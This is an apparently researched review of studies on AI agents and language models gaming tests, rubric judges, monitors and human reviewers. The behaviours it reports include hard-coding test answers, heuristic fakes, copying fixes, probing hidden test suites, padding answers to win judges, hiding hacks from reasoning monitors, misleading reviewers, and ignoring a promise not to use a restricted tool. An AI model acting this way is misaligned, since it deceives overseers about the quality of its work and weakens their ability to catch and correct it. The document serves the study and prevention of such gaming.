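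Asking models not to cheat barely helped. In METR's test of one task, with 20 runs per prompt, o3 gamed 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven newer agents gamed 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left most of the tests in a folder the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrote test answers into its code on 0.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2.1%. Sonnet 4 submitted "heuristic solutions" on another 20.7%, meaning programs that get many cases right without solving the general problem, for instance by always returning 0 for large inputs. The researchers count these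 as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, so Sonnet 4's reward-hacking rate is about 2% by their definition and about 23% if heuristic solutions are included.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of them and Sonnet 4 on three. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but a higher rate on faulty tests makes sense, since an honest solution to some of these problems had almost no chance of passing. Faulty tests can therefore lead models to game them, in addition to missing gaming when it happens.

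*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied longer jobs, such as cleaning a dataset and training a model on it. Every job had an honest solution and shortcuts like those agents often meet in practice. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the right answer, and a separate rule-based check searched the logs for exploits, so a run could be marked as both correct and gamed.

Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, though other differences in the two models' later training could also explain the gap. Where Thaman could read the models' reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale,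 usually that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete honestly while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and all 13 models took the shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be conclusive by itself, but an increase across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance.

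SpecBench has no log rules or human labels. It asks agents to build 30 systems, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests of individual features, and hidden tests combine those features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

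gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the system. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad a term for most purposes. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked alone but failed together, which also happens to programmers who are doing their best. The gap is better understood as how much a passing test report overstates the quality of the work.

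An earlier version of the same project comes close to an experiment missing from the maintainer studies, one that raises optimisation pressure in steps. Three models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether each gain carried over to training a full AI model. The gap between success on the small programs alone and success in full training grew from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100. Some of this gap doesn't indicate gaming, because speeding up one part may make no measurable difference to the whole. But the gap shouldn't have doubled with more search if the narrow measure had stayed equally informative.

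### Do more capable models game more?

The evidence is mixed. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. Gabor and colleagues found no clear overall trend over time, but they did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. In late 2025, however, NIST, the US standards agency, described an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception.

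Results for newer models also conflict. When Cursor blocked access to the web and version history, Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than a point, while the later Opus 4.8 Max's fell by 14.1 points. GPT models showed no similar increase in the drop from one version to the next. But Rogero also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same test set-up.

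The studies conflict partly because they count different things. A weak model gets a large SpecBench gap if it fails to build the system, even if it never cheats, whereas finding a fix in an obscure corner of a repository takes skill. A stronger model can probably solve more tasks honestly and also find more exploits on the tasks it can't solve. If so, gaming should decline on any fixed benchmark as models become able to solve its tasks, then reappear on harder ones. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule this out, and Thaman's harder variants fit it. So does *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a study of 20 hard tasks in which nearly every model searched the environment for an answer that wasn't there, mostly on the hardest problems.

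### Training with a monitor

The Qwen Team tried to stop gaming during training by judging how the model reached its solution as well as whether the tests passed. It had already removed later changes from the version histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it, but its model still found shortcuts. The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts on the training tasks, but 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts, so the reward favoured that behaviour.

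Attempts that interfered with the testing machinery passed only 41.5% of the time. Interference may still have helped, because a model may resort to it mainly on tasks where it is already stuck.

The team then trained its Qwen-Turbo model with and without a behaviour monitor. For each attempt, the monitor checked the commands, network access, files opened and edited, and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original change. A match brought a penalty.

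The team reports three measures besides the ordinary pass rate. The hack rate is the share of attempts that trigger the monitor, whether or not they pass. A gamed success passes the tests and triggers the monitor, while a clean success passes without triggering it. The last column here adds clean and gamed successes to give all passes.

| Benchmark | Clean successes, without → with monitor | Gamed successes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
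|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

With the monitor, gamed successes fell on average from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The hack rate fell from 37.76% to 1.31%. The total pass rate, which counts both gamed and clean successes, fell by 7.7 points, so a team that watched only the test score would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. In the run without a monitor, test scores could stay high late in training while clean successes dropped sharply.

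The pattern list had to be updated during training because the shortcuts change as the model learns. Rogero recounts that when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions in earlier work, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. In the monitored run, the team sampled recent attempts after each stretch of training, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looked for new kinds of shortcut in the sample, and recurring ones were added to the list for the next stretch.

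The main weakness is that the same monitor shaped the training and determines what counts as clean. If the model learned a shortcut that the list doesn't cover, every success it achieved with that shortcut counts as clean. METR warned in 2025 that penalising only what a monitor catches rewards a model for cheating in ways the monitor misses, and it suggested using monitors to find exploits and then fixing the scoring. The updates to the list make undetected shortcuts less likely, but the reviewing agent can miss them too.

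The monitor could also make the unmonitored model look worse than it was. Gui treats routine browsing of a project's history as honest engineering, but a monitor might flag it. A model that looks up a fix might also have solved the task without it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from Scale AI and Reflection AI's repair of SWE-Bench Pro. One frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the team blocked GitHub.

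For these reasons, the 20-point rise in clean successes probably mixes new ability with tasks the model could already have solved honestly. The result would still be worthwhile, because the model now solves the tasks honestly. The 0.56% figure is less trustworthy. People could test it by reading a random sample of the clean successes in full, without the pattern list.

### Repairing the tasks

Some gaming starts with a task that the model can't pass honestly, so the Qwen Team also screens its tasks. An AI agent explores each task and judges whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. It looks for faults such as instructions that refer to a private Slack discussion, or tests that expect a typo in the output. Training on the screened tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

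The best version of the filter had 76% precision against human labels when checking whether tests match instructions, which suggests that about a quarter of the tasks it approves on this criterion are still mismatched. Screening also can't add a test for something that neither the instructions nor the tests mention.

Dan and colleagues used people for the same job. Automated audits flagged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours judging the flags. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, had to solve each corrected task from the new text alone. The project repaired or dropped 480 tasks in all, including those fixed by wider changes to the grading software.

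Most of those faults made correct work fail. Only 56 of the 480 tasks had the kinds of fault that let weak work pass, which were instructions that gave away the answer and tests that covered too little. The team's engineers didn't write new tests, so the team dropped 33 of the 34 tasks whose tests covered too little and repaired the other one. Dropping tasks makes a benchmark cleaner, but a company can't use that fix when its own product has thin tests.

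Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added machine-generated tests to coding problems. On one problem, the false-positive rate fell from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. On another, that share fell by 7.33 percentage points because solutions labelled correct in the dataset had real bugs. In other cases the new tests were wrong, for example because they required programs to handle inputs the problem had ruled out. Someone had to inspect the cases to tell whether the solutions or the tests were at fault.

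Showing agents more tests doesn't reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that placed conflicting demands on tightly connected code.

### Isolating the environment

Isolation prevents the agent from accessing the answers and the grading system. Thaman combined stricter output checks, protected files, verification of each step and reduced file access, and the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still solved almost the same share of tasks (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

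Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to its own model, and they grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Under the old arrangement, a scripted agent could earn full marks without editing any source code by replacing a program that the grader relied on. Such changes don't carry over to the fresh copy, although a trick inside the submitted patch still does.

Isolation also can't remove what the model has memorized. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After Adams and colleagues closed the leak in the version history, they found it was the shallowest of several layers of exploits. Isolation is also awkward in ordinary work, where agents need documentation, old commits and the web to do it well.

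### How a held-out check wears out

A held-out check uses tests that the producer can't see and doesn't train on, such as the scenarios StrongDM stores outside the codebase. It catches crude special-casing well. In EvilGenie, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the held-out tests on the problems with sound tests. But three of Sonnet 4's heuristic solutions did pass, because the held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, and that collection covered too few cases.

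Every result that influences the next version also reveals something about the hidden tests. If a hidden check has 20 yes-or-no answers and reports only the total score, a producer can submit a guess, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. It can work out all 20 answers in at most 21 submissions, without seeing any of the questions.

A team can inflate its score on hidden tests without deliberately probing them. Suppose a program would handle 70% of all relevant cases, and a team makes 100 variants that are equally good. On 100 hidden tests, the variants' scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will average about 81%, and a team that picks that variant will think it has gained 11 points. This is another case of best-of-*n* selection on a noisy score, which here comes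 from the hidden tests.

In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied the same problem in science, where researchers choose their next analysis after seeing how the last one did on held-out data, so the guarantees that come with fresh data no longer hold. One of their remedies compares the results on the open and held-out data, reveals the held-out result only when the two clearly differ, and adds random noise. This keeps the held-out data useful for much longer, but not indefinitely.

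A coding team can do the equivalent by consulting the held-out check rarely, reporting as little as possible and replacing the tests regularly. Tests that supply the training reward aren't held out, even if the agent never sees them, because every update carries information about their results. Agents may also try to extract hidden tests directly. Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite.

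### When tests can replace a reader

Hardened tests can replace a human reader when people can define correct behaviour for every input that matters and the producer cannot reach the tests or the answers. Translating a function into another programming language comes close to meeting these conditions, provided the new code cannot call the old code. The old version gives the right output for any input, so a program can generate new inputs for each run and there is no fixed list of answers to memorise. Such tests are far better than a reader at catching faults that show up once in millions of operations, like the half-written data in the key-value store.

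Whether a test suite is good enough also depends on how hard the producer searches for ways to pass it. A suite with a rare gap may be good enough to check a single patch from an agent that has never trained on it, but not to serve as the reward over a long training run.

Tests can't replace a human reader when the intent includes things no test measures, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code or whether the agent left certain files alone. Tests also miss kinds of input that nobody thought to include. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The suite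 that guided its development contained only valid programs. Hardly anyone would read 186,000 lines to find that problem, but someone who checked the list of tests for gaps might have noticed it.

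## Model judges and rubrics: how they are gamed and hardened

A test suite can't measure whether health advice is sound or whether a web page is pleasant to use. For work like this, developers usually automate grading with a model judge, a language model that grades other work, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Much of the judge's input is text that the producer wrote, so a producer can raise its score by changing how an answer reads without making the answer better.

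### From a rubric to a reward

Suppose a user asks what to do about a toddler's fever. The rubric might give 4 points for listing the signs that call for a doctor, 3 for asking the child's age and 3 for stating a safe dose of medicine. The judge receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and checks whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that covers everything except the dose earns 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this method, in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, as common. Other judges read the whole rubric and give one overall score. When a question has a known answer, the judge may only need to check whether the model's answer matches it.

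Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise varies from one grading to the next and largely averages out over a long training run. Bias is a consistent error that depends on the answer, such as extra credit for a confident tone, and it doesn't average out.

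Many training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the error does little harm because it cancels out in the comparison. But if the judge gives higher scores to answers with headings, those answers score above the average slightly more often, and each update makes headings slightly more common, even if nobody knows the judge has this bias.

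*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a much cruder fault in some judges. Leading models sometimes accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer, while judges specially trained against such tricks almost never did. This fault is easy to fix once it is known, because no genuine answer is just a punctuation mark. Training a judge to ignore headings is harder, because good answers often have them too.

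### A jump from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. The project trained four small models with four mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The project also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that it never trained on.

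GPT-4o also graded the model's answers on SimpleQA. Measured accuracy stayed near 5% for about 400 training steps, then rose to about 95% over the next few hundred. None of the other 15 runs had a similar rise. A small model is unlikely to learn thousands of obscure facts that suddenly from unrelated questions, so Su checked how often the model's answers contained the reference answer or its main words.

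At the end of training, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. It marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer. By this measure, about 40 of the 47 answers marked correct (85%) were wrong. Su doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below 95%. If the model was right equally often when its score was 95%, more than nine in ten of the answers marked correct at that point were wrong.

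The model had learned to write much longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and a section of invented "Key context". GPT-4o's grading mistakes were also consistent. When Su had it grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, the score stayed between 32% and 34%, so averaging repeated grades would not have corrected the error.

The bias existed before training began. Su had GPT-4o rewrite the untrained model's answers with headings and bullets, keeping the content the same, and their score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Attributing this increase to bias assumes that the rewriting added no correct facts, and Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer.

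A person who compared a few of the accepted answers with the reference answers would have seen the problem almost at once. With 85% of the accepted answers wrong, two picked at random would include at least one wrong answer 98% of the time. The reader would have seen a question that needed a name or a date, then several headed sections of context and a confident answer that didn't match the reference. Without the reference, the reader would have had to know the facts, and the tidy layout might have made a wrong answer more convincing. Results on the held-out questions didn't reveal the problem, because the model had learned to exploit the judge that graded them.

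Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of examples and special rules, with a five-line instruction to judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem did not appear in any later run. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because 15 of the first 16 runs, which used the old judge, were also free of it. At that rate, ten runs would all be clean about half the time even if the new prompt were no better.

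### Biases planted on purpose

In most training runs, nobody knows which biases the judge has or what the true quality of an answer is. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a bias of their own. One judge grades each answer against its rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second judge looks for a single feature, and the training reward adds a bonus whenever that feature appears:

proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

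Training used only the total, but the researchers recorded both parts. They tried four features: particular words, warm or reassuring phrases, a fixed layout, and praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature in one run on instruction-following tasks and one on health questions.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, where the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward alone. Adding a bonus for self-praise lowered the final score to 36.1, while a bonus for particular words lowered it only to 44.4. Some of the models that exploited a bonus barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another model. Wang and colleagues suspect that its judge also gives higher scores for some of the features the bonuses rewarded.

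Shortcuts that often appeared in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. On health questions, reassuring phrases began to spread quickly at about step 68, and self-praise at about step 460. A plausible reason is that good health answers already tend to be reassuring, so rewarding quality also rewards reassurance. With only six runs, this is at most a rough pattern. A smaller bonus delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. In the health run that rewarded particular words, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3.

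Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect hacking from the training log. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the split between clean reward and bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, identifies a likely change, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to increase sharply. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each of 16 steps separately using three answers per step, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

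The run in which the model learned to end answers with phrases such as "feel free to ask" illustrates that difference. One such ending looks harmless, and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one and earlier answers didn't. A person who read a few recent samples would probably have missed this pattern, but would have caught Su's model in minutes. The detection test included only runs that had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

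The human validation in this study was small. To check the clean reward, two of the researchers divided up 24 evaluation steps, sampled from different runs, and scored the answers using the judge's own rubrics and guidelines. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is reasonable agreement, but 24 steps can't establish whether the judge stayed accurate late in the hacked runs, where accuracy mattered most. Because the researchers used the same rubrics, they also couldn't detect anything the rubrics left out. In a separate check, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. They mostly agreed on how visible the shortcut was, but they weren't rating quality.

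IFBench gives better evidence that the hacking did real damage, because it uses a program instead of a model judge to check whether a model followed instructions. A model trained on the clean reward scored 33.3, while the three hacked models from the instruction-following runs scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation on medical and science questions but didn't end it. Even with a stronger judge, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics tend to list what an answer should include, so a model can earn points by mentioning more things and loses none for false statements that no criterion covers. Zhuang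 and Hadfield-Menell's content feed failed the same way when its designers asked only for revenue and engagement.

The researchers measured these declines with a panel of other models, which they had calibrated against experts on individual criteria. They acknowledge that the panel may have some of the same failings as the judges it was checking.

*Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly leaving some of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, with all answers to a given question scored on the same remaining criteria. A template designed to satisfy every criterion then gets a high reward less reliably. This should help against answers built around the rubric's known criteria, but it can't add missing ones. If no criterion penalises false statements, someone has to read the answers, notice the false statements and add a criterion for them.

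### What judges do well

Model judges can still grade ordinary work well. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of setting up a model judge on material that experts had already graded, including argumentative essays and biology answers. The simplest method, which gives the model one rubric and asks for a score, worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline automated graders.

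In several cases this single-rubric judge matched or beat non-expert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. This strongly supports using one when the realistic alternative is a non-specialist with a rubric and a long queue. More elaborate set-ups often did worse. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria lowered accuracy, and some automatically optimised prompts fitted the quirks of the artificial examples used to tune them.

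Dev and colleagues call their human comparison "a small, preliminary pilot" and advise developers to check judges against experts before relying on them. The study also didn't test the judges on a model trained to score well with them. In Su's case, about one in eight of the answers that GPT-4o accepted from the untrained model were wrong. After training, 85% of the accepted answers were wrong, with the same judge and questions. A judge's accuracy before a model is trained against it is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy as a reward.

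### A judge that uses the page

A judge is harder to game if it relies less on what the producer wrote and more on what the work does. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes training models to build web pages, which judges scored by looking at screenshots and source code. The models learned to pad their pages with ever more styling and script code because longer code got higher scores.

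The team then built an interactive judge. A model reads the page's structure and the rubric, then lists actions to try, such as clicking a menu, filling in a form or pressing a key. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records the result. A judge then scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the rubric. Code that adds nothing to how the page looks or works should earn little or nothing. Training with this judge led to higher test scores than training with the static judges, and code length stayed stable.

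The team also trained an intermediate version of its Qwen3.7-Plus model on the best of four attempts at each task, as chosen by the interactive judge. The model's score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84, so the gain wasn't limited to the judge's own scores. The comparison was with the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a static judge, which doesn't use the page, would also have achieved.

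Running the page produces new evidence, whereas five more judges reading the same code would have had the same blind spots. Some gaps remain because the interactive judge still reads the source code and plans all its actions in advance, since deciding them one at a time would be slower and less reliable. A page could respond correctly to the planned clicks and fail on anything else. A model might learn to produce such pages during a long training run, although the Qwen Team doesn't report seeing this.

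### More judges and fresh human labels

Teams often add more judges to correct one judge's errors, but this helps less than it seems to when the judges' errors overlap. Kohli's panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes. The Qwen Team had two of its models judge 671 web tasks completed by eight models. The two judges ranked the eight almost identically but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages.

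These figures measure different things, and ties may explain some of the low agreement with people. But a judge can rank models well across hundreds of tasks and still be unreliable on a single answer. Training rewards single answers, so agreement between two judges' rankings is little evidence that either is safe to train on.

Giving a model judge more information can help more than collecting more votes from it. When the Qwen Team used a model to check whether a coding task's tests matched its instructions, increasing the number of votes from three to five raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but giving the judge worked examples and the original fix raised the score from 75.0 to 81.2. The difference is modest, but it is consistent with the votes sharing errors that more information can correct.

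A second judge can also be useful outside the reward, where training can't directly exploit it. If scores from the training judge keep rising but scores from a judge in a different model family don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gains under weak judges did not carry over to a panel of judges from other model families that were kept outside the reward. But if both judges give higher scores to the same kind of padding, their scores will rise together and the comparison won't reveal the exploitation.

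Human labels can expose errors that all the judges share. People grade a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. The team then compares the two sets of grades and corrects the prompt, the rubric or the judge. The answers have to come from the current model, as in Bai and colleagues' weekly comparisons. Sampling high-scoring answers more heavily also helps, since exploits are concentrated among them. The number of labels a team needs depends mainly on how rare the errors are.

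Judges have to be corrected for as long as training continues. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the verifier has to keep changing with it. That rule is sensible for judges, but each correction also changes what the model can learn about getting a high score.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even if the user asked for something else. This is more general than learning that a particular judge gives higher scores for headings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. When a model late in training was asked for a random odd number and also shown some stray-looking data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, it answered 4.

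To measure this tendency, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents written to look like news articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that graders preferred a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents said the opposite. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

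grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when the leadership prefers them.

If the shares were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap near zero. Using two opposing authorities matters because documents about comprehensions might make any model use them more often just by mentioning them.

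Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities training run, before any safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The gap stayed small when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had taught it that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

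The measure did reasonably well on models whose tendencies were already known. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards increased its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, which fit the view of Redwood Research, which trained both models, that Kimi had learned to hack less strongly. The main result comes from one training run of an older model, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

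If newer models behave in the same way, a better judge solves only part of the problem. A model that optimizes for high grades can behave honestly when it predicts that honesty will earn one and stop when it predicts that nobody is grading. A good score doesn't show whether a model is honest only for the grade or for other reasons.

### Penalising the discussion of shortcuts

One response to gaming is to have the judge read the model's reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which penalties affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

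Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results: language associated with hacking fell by 61% over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. A team that monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

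In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, though this compares only two small runs. Google now cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which keeps the reasoning more useful for spotting shortcuts.

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour self-serving reasoning even when the reward never evaluates it directly, because such reasoning can lead to actions that score well. The incentive to break a rule depends on the reward gained, the penalty and the chance of being caught. If a violation gains 1 point of reward, a monitor catches 10% of violations, and the penalty is 5 points, the expected penalty is 0.5 points and breaking the rule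 yields an average net gain of 0.5 points. A penalty of 20 points would make the violation a net loss until the model learned to cut its chance of being caught below 5%.

Baum analyses incentives but doesn't measure how often this happens. In Google's comparison run, the model kept discussing its hacks when it wasn't penalised for doing so, which suggests that reasoning can remain informative for at least part of training. But even in that run, someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the hacks the model never mentioned, so somebody also has to check the solutions.

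## How human checkpoints fail

A person who checks a model's solutions is also an evaluator, and the model can learn to satisfy that person without doing the work. Krentsel and colleagues count code review as an acceptance procedure, alongside test suites and proofs. Human verdicts also vary when nobody is gaming them, as with the maintainers who accepted only 68% of patches their own projects had merged.

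*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes what a developer wants, such as a correct answer, from what a person with limited time will approve. Training usually optimises an automated prediction of that approval, so a model can get better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

### Work that only looks right

An early case came from the clip-comparison method that Christiano and colleagues used to train agents on Pong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, the evaluators saw the scene from a single camera. The robot learned to hold its claw in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on video. More careful evaluators might well have made the same mistake, because the video gave little sense of depth. OpenAI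 fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged work the models produced before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

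| Task and training reward | Wrong work accepted, before → after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions, reward model built on general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their wrong programs were harder to read but passed all the tests reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

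Later work casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. If the model can't find the right answer and its grader can't identify it, training can teach the model little except how to sound persuasive. Chandna and colleagues fixed both faults for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the gaming disappeared. When they used the newer model but kept the old faults, accuracy stayed near chance but the gaming still did not appear, so the original result seems fragile.

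Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people. The reviewers in that study did accept more wrong answers, but it is uncertain how often a competent training run would produce a model that fools them.

The programming result is somewhat more reliable, though the training code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. It is also more relevant to review loops, because the training involved no person or reward model. Wen and colleagues found in a pilot that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. The people who later reviewed its programs relied on much the same check that the model had trained on. A human checkpoint at the end of an automated loop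 adds little if the reviewer checks the same things that the automated signal measures.

That suggests improving the reward as well as the reviewer. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Watching a system that is usually right

People can also miss faults that nobody has hidden. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of using one's own judgement, and complacency is the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Someone who supervises a coding agent while doing other work has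 their attention divided in the same way.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a slower problem in chemical plants and cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which are mostly rare and difficult. Skills fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when those tasks come up. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Workers who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

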